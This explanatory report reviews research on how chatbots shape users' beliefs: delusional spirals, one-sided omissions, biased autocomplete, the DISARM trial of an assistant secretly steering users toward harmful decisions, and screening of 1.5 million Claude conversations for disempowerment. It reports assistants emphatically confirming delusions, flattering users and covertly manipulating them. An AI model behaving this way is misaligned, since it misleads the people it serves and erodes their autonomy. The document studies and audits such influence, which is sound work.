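The logs can't show whether the user or the chatbot started a spiral. One user came to believe, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they had invented a way to see into the future. Another gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness. The chatbot seems to have started the first spiral and the user the second, but either user could have had the idea before opening the chat, and logs often omit part of a person's history. The logs also don't show what the same users would have done after different replies.

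The sample also can't show how common spirals are. The researchers looked for people who had been harmed and excluded logs without evidence of delusions. They had no count of people who had similar conversations without harm, so they couldn't calculate the risk of a spiral or how much a chatbot's flattery adds to it.

### Testing for influence in both directions

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 19 people, collected through the same support organization and media contacts. They labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model, assuming that each delusional message raises the odds of later ones by an amount that fades over time. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit much worse, whereas it should have made little difference if chatbots merely echoed their users.

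| Direction of influence | Strength (log odds) | Messages until half has faded | Average influence (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's earlier messages to later ones | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's earlier messages to later ones | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The third column counts only messages from the side being influenced. Users affected chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots' effect on users was weaker and lasted longer. The largest average influence was that of chatbots' earlier messages on their own later ones, so a delusion tended to persist once a chatbot had endorsed it.

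This analysis tests for Granger causality, which means that one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. Mehta and colleagues note that this does not prove causation. Labelling errors are one reason. Suppose a user hints at a delusion too subtly for the labeller to notice, the chatbot repeats it openly, and the user then does the same. The chatbot's message will help predict the user's next one, even if the user would have said the same thing anyway. The labeller missed about 20% of users' delusional messages in the validation check, and the statistical model treats the labels as error-free.

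In a separate set of conversations between people and models, *PRISM-X* (2026) found that each side influenced how relationship-seeking the other's messages were. The user's effect on the model (0.139) was nearly twice the model's effect on the user (0.074). Simulated users responded differently from people, so rerunning conversations with them may not reproduce this mutual influence.

An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, but researchers can test mutual influence on safer topics. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 people decisions such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and for each decision the researchers randomly assigned them to chat with an AI before choosing or to choose without a chat. The suggested opening message to the AI stated which way they leaned.

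Although the AI mostly gave arguments for the user's side, chatting with it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Instructing the AI to be more supportive weakened this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chat. An assistant that echoes a user's view therefore doesn't necessarily strengthen it. The experiment measures the effect of the whole exchange without needing to divide it between the user and the AI.

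### What the assistant left out

Removing messages can't reveal the effect of an omission, such as A2's failure to mention low iron. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for models that check AI-written clinical notes, because an omission gives them nothing to cite. The paper's remedy is to list what a note should contain and check for each item.

For a conversation, this means comparing the assistant's messages with a reference set, a list of points drawn from experts or from other good answers to the same question. A short one for the tiredness conversation might look like this:

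| Point in the reference set | In A2? | By the end of A3? |
|---|---|---|
| An underactive thyroid can cause cold hands | Yes | Yes |
| Low iron can cause cold hands | No | Yes |
| A blood test can check the thyroid | No | Yes |
| Many healthy people have cold hands | No | No |

A3 fills two of the gaps, but only after the user has asked for a thyroid test. Recording when each point appears distinguishes information that came late from information the user never received.

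Conlon and Schwardmann used a reference list of 201 considerations for and against the choices in their experiment. For a task that paid people to count things, the list included the good hourly wage as a reason for and boredom as a reason against. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to check which considerations the AI had raised in each conversation. The regression results imply that the AI raised about 40% of the considerations supporting the user's leaning and 26% of those opposing it.

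The paper reports this gap as 28.7 percentage points, but that figure is an interaction term that adds together the gaps for the two possible leanings, which average about 14 points. Users could have caused some of the gap by raising particular arguments during the chat. To rule this out, Conlon and Schwardmann examined the AI's first replies to standard opening messages that differed only in the stated leaning. The gap was still about 12 points (31% versus 20%).

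The AI left out most considerations on both sides, and no useful answer could include everything. An uneven pattern of omissions is therefore more informative than their number. In medicine, though, a single omission can matter a lot. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models' answers for harm from what they omitted and from what they said. The lowest average score for omissions (0.79) was higher than the highest for harmful statements (0.61).

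The reference set can also have gaps, especially if a model writes or checks it. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys that researchers had altered. The models caught 71–86% of the added wrong answers but only 10–15% of the removed correct ones. Counting the points in an answer also doesn't show whether each one is complete. *Beyond Omission* (2026) warns that an answer can include a safeguard but leave out the condition that goes with it.

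A reference set shows what the user wasn't told, but not whether telling them would have changed anything. Testing that would take another randomized comparison, between A2 and the same message with a sentence about low iron added.

### What the user read elsewhere

The user could have learned about thyroid tests from a health website between A2 and U3, and a chat log wouldn't show this. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) studied how often people browse the web around the time they use assistants. They used a panel of people in the United States and Great Britain who had agreed to let software record their activity. The researchers grouped events into sessions separated by at least 30 minutes of inactivity.

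In February 2026, 34.1% of sessions with an assistant showed no outside web activity, averaged so that each user counted equally. The figure gives an exaggerated impression of how often a chat log contains the whole inquiry, because most of these sessions had only one prompt and one response:

| Sessions with no outside web activity | Share of all assistant sessions |
|---|---|
| One prompt and one response | 19.0% |
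| Longer use within one assistant conversation | 7.4% |
| More than one assistant conversation | 7.7% |

The other 65.9% of sessions included some web activity, though not necessarily related to the same question. The researchers counted any page outside the assistants, so a session in which someone asked about tiredness and then bought shoes would be included. They recorded web searches between assistant messages in 8.7% of sessions. Web activity before the first message was more common, at 51.9%, so some users probably arrived with ideas they had just read.

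The share without web activity also depends on how researchers define and observe a session. It was 37.8% when users weren't weighted equally, and it ranged from 46.9% with a 15-minute cutoff to 29.2% with a 60-minute cutoff. Among people with recorded browsing every day of the month, it was 26.7%. The software didn't record use of assistants' mobile apps, and no browsing record would include a conversation with a doctor or a relative.

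Asking users what they know and believe before the first message would account for much of their earlier reading. What they read between messages is harder to account for because the assistant may have prompted it. If A2 leads the user to search for thyroid symptoms and the user finds a website that recommends a test, the wording of U3 comes from the website, but A2 is still one of the causes of U3.

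Random assignment works well for measuring A2's total effect, which includes any reading that A2 prompted. Separating the website's contribution would require knowing what the user read and when. Iannelli and Ai excluded the text of chats and pages to protect privacy, so their data can't show whether a page and a chat concerned the same subject. In a smaller study, researchers could ask volunteers to note where each new idea came from as they go, although the volunteers won't always know.

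## Whether showing people the influence changes its effect

An account of influence can be useful to a user even if it can't measure exactly how much each message contributed. Someone who learns that the assistant mentioned the thyroid first might go back and ask about sleep. They might also ignore the information, or trust the assistant more because the software seems transparent.

In the tiredness conversation, a display could take several forms:

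| Display | What the user might see after U3 |
|---|---|
| Marked text | The word "thyroid" in U3, highlighted because the assistant used it first |
| Timeline | A1 offers thyroid signs, A2 lists them, U3 asks for a thyroid test |
| Note on origins | "You raised tiredness. The assistant raised the thyroid." |
| Alternatives | "Sleep and stress haven't come up since A1. A2 left out low iron." |

Software could produce almost all of this from the log, except the remark about low iron, which requires a reference set. The displays show sequence or, at most, dependence, so a label such as "The assistant led you to ask this" would be an overstatement.

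A display that made people ignore helpful messages such as A3 would do harm, so the most informative experiments measure responses to good and bad AI content separately.

### Marking AI text as people write

*The Hallmark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2024) describes HaLLMark, a 2023 writing tool with GPT-4 in a side panel. When a writer pastes in GPT-4's text, the editor highlights it in orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. Any part the writer rewrites loses its highlight and counts as the writer's own. Writers can also mark text in green as "AI-influenced". A timeline shows when they wrote and when they prompted, and a pie chart shows how much of the text came from each source.

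Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with a plain chat panel and editor, in varying order.

| Average | Plain chat panel | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story that was unchanged AI text | 13.66% | 3.48% |
| Prompts asking for new content | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| Prompts asking for edits | 2.65 | 2.86 |
| Comfort with publishing under their own name (1–7) | 3.39 | 4.92 |

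Writers consulted GPT-4 about as often with HaLLMark as without it, but kept much less of its wording. They may still have taken as many of its ideas, because rewording a sentence was enough to remove the orange highlighting. One writer said the highlighting "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". Writers applied the green label, meant for borrowed ideas, to 2.99% of their text, but the label relies on people noticing the influence and admitting it. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect influenced text automatically and gave up because the results weren't reliable enough.

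The setting may also have exaggerated the effect. Before the session, participants read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing, which probably made them more anxious to keep the orange share low.

A display can also reassure people that they are using AI less than they feared. One HaLLMark user worried about overusing AI, then saw that 90% or 95% of the writing was their own. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), four students tried an editor with live bars showing how similar their draft was to AI text they had consulted. One student tried to push the bars down, while another concluded from them, "I could rely more on it".

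Such bars are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a separate experiment, Welzel and Vincent asked 47 people to complete two writing tasks about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. They then measured how similar in meaning each answer was to the AI suggestion for that task, on a scale from −1 to 1. Answers written with the suggestion averaged 0.68 and unaided answers averaged 0.64, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A writer who saw a score of 0.68 might think the AI had shaped most of their answer, even though people who never saw the suggestion scored nearly as high. The four students chose their own topics, so they had no unaided answers to compare theirs with.

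### When the mark disappears

Many writing tools distinguish AI text only until the writer accepts it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that shows a suggestion of up to one sentence in grey when the writer asks for it. If the writer accepts the suggestion, it turns black like the rest of the text. Someone rereading the finished document can't tell which sentences began as suggestions, although the software's log still records this.

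The paper recommends five design patterns:

- Offer suggestions only when the writer asks.
- Keep them short.
- Match them to the writer's style.
- Present the assistant as a coach who helps with tone and audience, not as a co-author.
- Mark AI text while the writer is deciding whether to accept it.

The evidence for the last pattern is weak, because every AI-assisted task in the study used the same grey text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the grey marking doesn't last. They suggest that future tools include faint permanent highlighting, a running percentage of AI text, and a revision history that separates the writer's edits from accepted suggestions.

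Their experiment does show that a writer's sense of ownership is a poor substitute for such a record. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" called Emma. Accepted suggestions made up about 30% of the assisted texts. On a seven-point scale, participants felt 1.03 points less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter, though the different kinds of writing may account for some of the gap. For a random half of participants, the software personalized suggestions to match a sample of their earlier writing. This group's texts contained about five percentage points more AI writing than the other group's, yet they felt 0.43 points more ownership.

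### A warning about mistakes

The easiest way to inform people is a general disclaimer. Two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 tested whether one could counter the influence of a biased autocomplete assistant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardized tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote without the assistant, and others received suggestions that favoured one side.

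Afterwards, people rated their position from 1 to 5, and those with the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those without it. About three-quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions also influenced people more than the same arguments presented as a fixed list. This suggests that the effect depends partly on receiving the arguments while writing.

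The half-point average includes people who accepted none of the suggestions. Their views may not have moved, since a large shift among the others could produce the same average. If their views did move, a tool like HaLLMark would show them an essay with no AI text.

A disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't protect people from the assistant's influence. One likely reason is that it warned them about mistakes, while the bias came from the assistant's choice of arguments. When one participant typed "In my view," the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. A reader who checked this for mistakes would find that the amendment does ban such punishment and that many people make this argument. Readers can't detect the bias by checking arguments one at a time.

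The result suggests that designers can't rely on just any kind of disclosure, but it provides little evidence about the effect of showing users a trace of their own session. A note such as "All nine suggestions so far have argued against the death penalty" would reveal the slant directly. To test whether it helps, researchers could repeat the experiment and randomly assign people to see that note, the general disclaimer or neither.

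### Asking for a reason

Another approach is to make people think before they accept a suggestion. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with students on a data science course. The students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggested revisions. Four were sound. The researchers had designed the others to contain particular flaws:

- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
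- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure that didn't suit a proposal

The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
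| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted an average of about 1.6 of the four flawed suggestions, compared with 2.6 for students who did not. Both groups accepted about the same number of sound suggestions, so the requirement made students more selective without making them less willing to accept AI advice in general.

Extra clicks alone didn't seem to help. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did so, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight one by one. Every student also saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, so the note's effect is unknown, but students clearly still made many errors after seeing it.

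Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Only 14 rejections of the made-up theory mentioned that it might be false, while 18 objected solely that it was irrelevant or contradicted the student's hypothesis. A student who rejects false evidence because it contradicts their hypothesis may reject true evidence for the same reason. Tao and colleagues also point out that students who recognized that the theory was made up often knew the subject already, so asking for reasons could help well-prepared students the most.

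It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Having to write a reason may have slowed students down, or it may have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally get from a current model, so the difference between the groups is more meaningful than the acceptance rates. The study didn't measure whether the revised proposals were better.

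In a chat, the equivalent would be for the assistant to ask a question before following up on its own offer. Before listing thyroid symptoms, for example, it could ask what makes the user suspect their thyroid. A user who answers "You mentioned it" has identified where the idea came from without being shown. Asking before every message would be tiresome, so a designer might save the question for offers that would narrow the conversation to one explanation.

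### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Displays of influence are explanations, and people can trust an explanation that is wrong. In a related study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail) and whether it came with links to sources. Participants could also write a follow-up question they would like to ask.

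| Added to Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Own answers correct overall | Wrote a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 68% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 28% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 41% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 19% |

(The last two columns average the results for right and wrong answers.)

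Without sources, explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5. People's own answers became slightly more accurate overall, but only because half of Theta's answers were right. If Theta had always been wrong, the explanations would have made people less accurate. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when those answers were false.

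The last column matters most for a user's line of inquiry. Adding an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask something else from 68% to 28%. When Theta was wrong, the drop was almost as large, from 65.3% to 27.6%. A neat summary of how the assistant influenced a conversation could have the same effect, leaving the user satisfied when they should have asked more. Kim and colleagues didn't test such summaries, and their explanations supported an answer without describing how it came about.

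People seemed to be more careful when an explanation contradicted itself. In those cases, 69.7% of people agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. However, the contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three of the twelve questions rather than being assigned at random, and people may have found those wrong answers less plausible anyway.

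People also tend to ignore information that takes effort to reach. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole gap. Still, probably only a minority of users would open an influence display hidden behind a button.

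### Disclosing manipulation during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial that comes much closer to showing people a trace of their own conversation. They recruited 488 people to seek advice from an assistant that secretly tried to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM, an interface that labels the assistant's tactics.

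After the assistant's third reply, DISARM works as follows:

1. A notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social).
2. Small tags appear under the earlier replies that used a tactic, and under later ones as they arrive.
3. If the user opens a tagged reply, the interface highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, explains how it may be affecting them and describes the hidden aim it may serve.
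4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label gives the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the tactics and aims, and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

An earlier version also had a detailed panel that was always open. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people and found that users rarely looked at the panel. Users did notice the tags, because they were already reading the replies above them.

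Participants rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after sending at least seven messages. The average shift towards the assistant's aim was 78% smaller with DISARM than in the ordinary chat. The DISARM group also considered the advice more biased and the assistant less ethical and less reliable.

DISARM's results are strong evidence that specific disclosures during a conversation can work where a vague disclaimer failed. The notices may partly be reversing belief changes that had already happened. In the belief traces collected by Moore and colleagues, people whose beliefs changed a lot mostly changed them in the first few messages, and DISARM's first notice comes only after three replies. An extra rating just before that notice would show whether beliefs had already changed.

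The trial can't show how much the trace contributed. Everyone in the DISARM group also received the notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which is far more alarming than "AI can make mistakes". That notice alone might have produced much of the 78%. People who have just learned that a chatbot is manipulating them may also report smaller changes because they don't want to look gullible. A third group that received the notice without the tags or summary would help separate the effect of the trace from the effect of the notice and this possible underreporting.

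The trial also had no honest assistant. All the steering was harmful, so a display that made people distrust everything would have scored well. To rule this out, researchers would need a measure like the one in the student experiment, where some of the advice was good and some was bad.

DISARM's accuracy depends on access to the assistant's plan, which an outside tool wouldn't have. The assistant had to choose a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from those choices. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model barely agreed with either of them (0.01 to 0.11). A tool that used such a model would attach many wrong labels, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that users might believe them.

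DISARM also labels what the assistant does, not what the user takes from it. In the tiredness conversation, the focus on the thyroid didn't come from a hidden plan, so the interface would have nothing to tag. The log alone would be enough to produce a note that the assistant had raised the thyroid first, but the trial didn't test such notes.

Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) chatted with a companion called Day for a month, then looked through charts of their message counts, topics and session lengths. The charts helped them reflect on when they had led the conversation and when they had merely responded. The study used the charts as an aid to reflection, so it doesn't show whether seeing patterns in their own behaviour weakens a chatbot's influence on people.

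## Using influence analyses to oversee AI systems

A display like DISARM helps one person judge one conversation. Developers and regulators need to know how an assistant affects people across millions of conversations, most of which nobody will ever read. No single method can tell them, so an audit has to combine several, roughly in this order:

| Step | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the influence of concern | A definition, with cases that count and cases that don't | Replies that narrow a vague symptom to one cause without good reason |
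| Screen many conversations | Logs, and a classifier with known error rates | The share of health conversations with such a reply |
| Read or test a sample | Human judgments of flagged and unflagged conversations | Doctors check whether the narrowing was justified |
| Estimate the effect | Random assignment of real people | Users get either a narrow reply or a broad one, then rate each possible cause |
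| Compare with a standard | A rule or reference result chosen in advance | How patients' beliefs change after talking to a doctor |
| Change the model and measure again | The same measurements on both versions at the same time | Half of users get the new model |

Developers can use screening to measure how often a kind of reply occurs, but they need experiments to find out whether it changes anyone's mind. Without screening first, they would have to guess which of thousands of behaviours to test.

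### Screening 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) screened 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to the logs.

One concern is situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

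A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning the chance a conversation creates for this to happen. They rated three kinds:

| Kind of potential | What a "severe" rating means |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusional beliefs or makes up information. |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the assistant. |
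| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life. |

The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make users easier to influence: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.
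3. Opus 4.5 wrote a description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group, so that researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though still more common than 1 in 10,000.

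Rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health and about 5% of those about society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40% of use, was below 1%. (These figures include moderate cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.076%.)

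Users usually invited the influence. In conversations with reality distortion potential, the assistant most often agreed emphatically with something the user already believed, and it rarely invented claims outright. Some users described ordinary events as proof that people were watching them, and the assistant replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In value judgment cases, users nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative.

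The rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. Over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. False alarms could also inflate the rates. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 3,000 of the others as severe, it would produce about 500 false alarms, or nearly half the total.

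### Why potential isn't observed harm

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own illness, so the doctor could do a lot of harm, but a good one doesn't. Similarly, someone who has an assistant write a difficult message to their brother may send it and be glad they did, or regret it, and the rating for action distortion would be the same in both cases.

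Two of the three ratings also depend largely on the user's behaviour. If people start asking for more decisions, the rate of action distortion potential can rise even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The researchers also looked for evidence of harm and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In some of these, users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed. Signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some users sent a message the assistant had drafted, then came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm, because the search for harm also covered moderate cases.

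These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it. No signs of distorted value judgments appeared in this sample, but someone who has adopted another's values may not notice for years.

A screen can also miss influence that looks harmless. The tiredness conversation would probably be rated "none" or "mild", because the assistant's facts are correct and the user stays in charge and plans two sensible blood tests. Yet A2 came just before a 35-point jump in the user's belief. If thousands of people had similar conversations and only some went on to A3, the effect on their beliefs about their health could be considerable.

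### Why approval ratings are a poor safeguard

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons already give developers an easy measure of whether conversations go well. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

The ratings reflected harm that users recognized. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments got a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But conversations with signs of distorted beliefs got a higher share than average, presumably because people who have adopted a false belief think they have learned something. A developer watching the ratings would therefore miss the cases where users were most misled.

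This doesn't prove that people like being disempowered, because only some users give ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply.

Approval also affects training. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores to reward the assistant. The researchers tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit disempowering ones. Picking the replies it scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering replies or increase it by much. Developers therefore can't assume that ordinary training removes the problem.

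### From flagged conversations to measured effects

The next step is to have people read a sample, but reading only flagged conversations would find false alarms but miss the cases the model failed to flag. Checking unflagged conversations at random is inefficient when the behaviour is rare. If readers found no severe cases among 300 of them, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit is approximately three divided by the sample size), which is 13 times the reported rate of severe reality distortion potential. Readers would learn more from conversations rated "moderate", where the model is most likely to have missed severe cases.

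An auditor can tell from reading a conversation that a reply was biased or that the user relied on it, but needs an experiment to find out what difference the reply made. Suppose auditors confirm that the assistant often answers "Am I wrong?" by condemning the user's partner. The developer could randomly give some users a verdict and others questions about what they want from the relationship, then ask both groups a month later what they decided and whether they regret it.

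Doing this with people in a crisis would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues say immediate safety should come first for such users, even if that somewhat limits their autonomy. Evidence about severe cases will therefore have to come mostly from volunteers discussing milder problems, and it may underestimate the effect on vulnerable people.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

An experiment can show that an assistant moved people's opinions by one point on a ten-point scale, but not whether their opinions should have changed. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) addresses this second question by comparing the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls.

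In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives their views on policy proposals. They read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, question competing experts, and give their views again. The change in their average view is an estimate of how the public would change its mind if it had time to think.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total:

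| Poll | Participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and alternative energy |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The prompt encouraged people to treat the model as a discussion partner, and the researchers did not instruct the model to persuade them. Discussions lasted about ten minutes.

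For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The six models had similar effects.

The travel group showed no such association, so Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic was responsible. That is likely, but the travel group was a third as large as the discussion group, which made an association harder to detect. Directly testing the difference between the two groups would provide stronger evidence.

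The results also only partly resembled those of the polls. In the America in One Room polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale. After the AI conversations, it hardly changed (+0.03). Deliberation had also brought views closer together, whereas the AI conversations left them slightly more spread out, though the increase wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group. Sycophancy is one possible reason, since a model may agree with a user in ways that a stranger from the other party wouldn't, but the experiment didn't test this.

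The study gave another reason to distrust users' approval. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these measures, but the two models changed people's views in much the same way.

### The case for this standard and the objections

The main argument for using deliberative polls is that people can accept the procedure without agreeing on the right answer. A supporter and an opponent of higher taxes will probably never agree on which way an assistant should move opinion, but both might accept balanced information and discussion with opponents as fair ways to change someone's mind. Participants also learn facts, and they change their views mostly for reasons they accept.

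Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several objections:

- Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, so the process can't be completely free of bias.
- The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from the United States.
- Polls go out of date. The researchers excluded immigration, for example, because too much had changed since the last poll.
- A model might give better information than the poll did, in which case moving people the other way would be an improvement.

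Another objection is that agreement on direction doesn't show how the model changed people's minds. In a separate article, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt note that a model could move people the "right" way with faulty or one-sided arguments. They also have to assume that a different random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in roughly the same way.

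The choice of statistic causes a further problem. A correlation measures whether two sets of changes follow the same pattern, and ignores their overall size and any constant difference between them. These invented results show why that matters:

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change with model X | Change with model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| C | −1 | −3 | +1 |

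Models X and Y both have a correlation of 1 with the poll. But X moves people three times as far as deliberation did, and Y increases support for proposal C, which deliberation made less popular. An auditor should therefore look at the changes as well as the correlation. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning, but they don't regard a correlation of 1 as ideal and don't want developers to train models to maximize the correlation.

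### Judging the means or the resulting belief

Two other standards don't require a poll. One is whether the assistant deceived the user or bypassed their ability to reason. The other is whether the user ended up with more accurate beliefs.

| Standard | Works well for | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Lies, threats and false urgency | One-sided selections of true facts |
| Accuracy | Questions with a known answer | Questions of value, and true beliefs reached by bad reasoning |
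| Resemblance to deliberation | Policy questions with a recent poll | Bad arguments that happen to push the same way |

A standard based on the means of influence can apply to a single conversation, which makes it attractive for law. But the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted were hard to label reliably and didn't reliably predict how much people changed their minds. A standard based on accuracy works well for conspiracy theories, but not for questions that fact-checking can't settle, such as how high taxes should be.

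For the tiredness conversation, the blood tests would eventually provide a rough standard of accuracy. It is rough because a 40% belief that the thyroid is the cause can be reasonable even if the test comes back normal. Deliberative polls don't cover one person's tiredness, but researchers could build a substitute by recording how patients' beliefs change during a long consultation with a doctor. It is harder to think of a substitute for conversations about whether to leave a partner. This is a serious gap, because Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships.

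Kroner Dale and colleagues recommend using their benchmark alongside tests of whether a model increases belief in true information and represents different viewpoints fairly. That seems right, because each test can catch failures the benchmark misses.

### Changing the model and measuring again

Once an audit finds a problem, the developer can change the model's instructions or training. Comparing conversations before and after the change is a poor way to check whether it worked. In the rated conversations, for example, disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems.

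Running both versions at once and randomly assigning users to each solves this, but it takes many conversations when the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe reality distortion potential from 0.076% to 0.038%, a developer would need roughly 62,000 conversations with each version, and more if many came from the same users.

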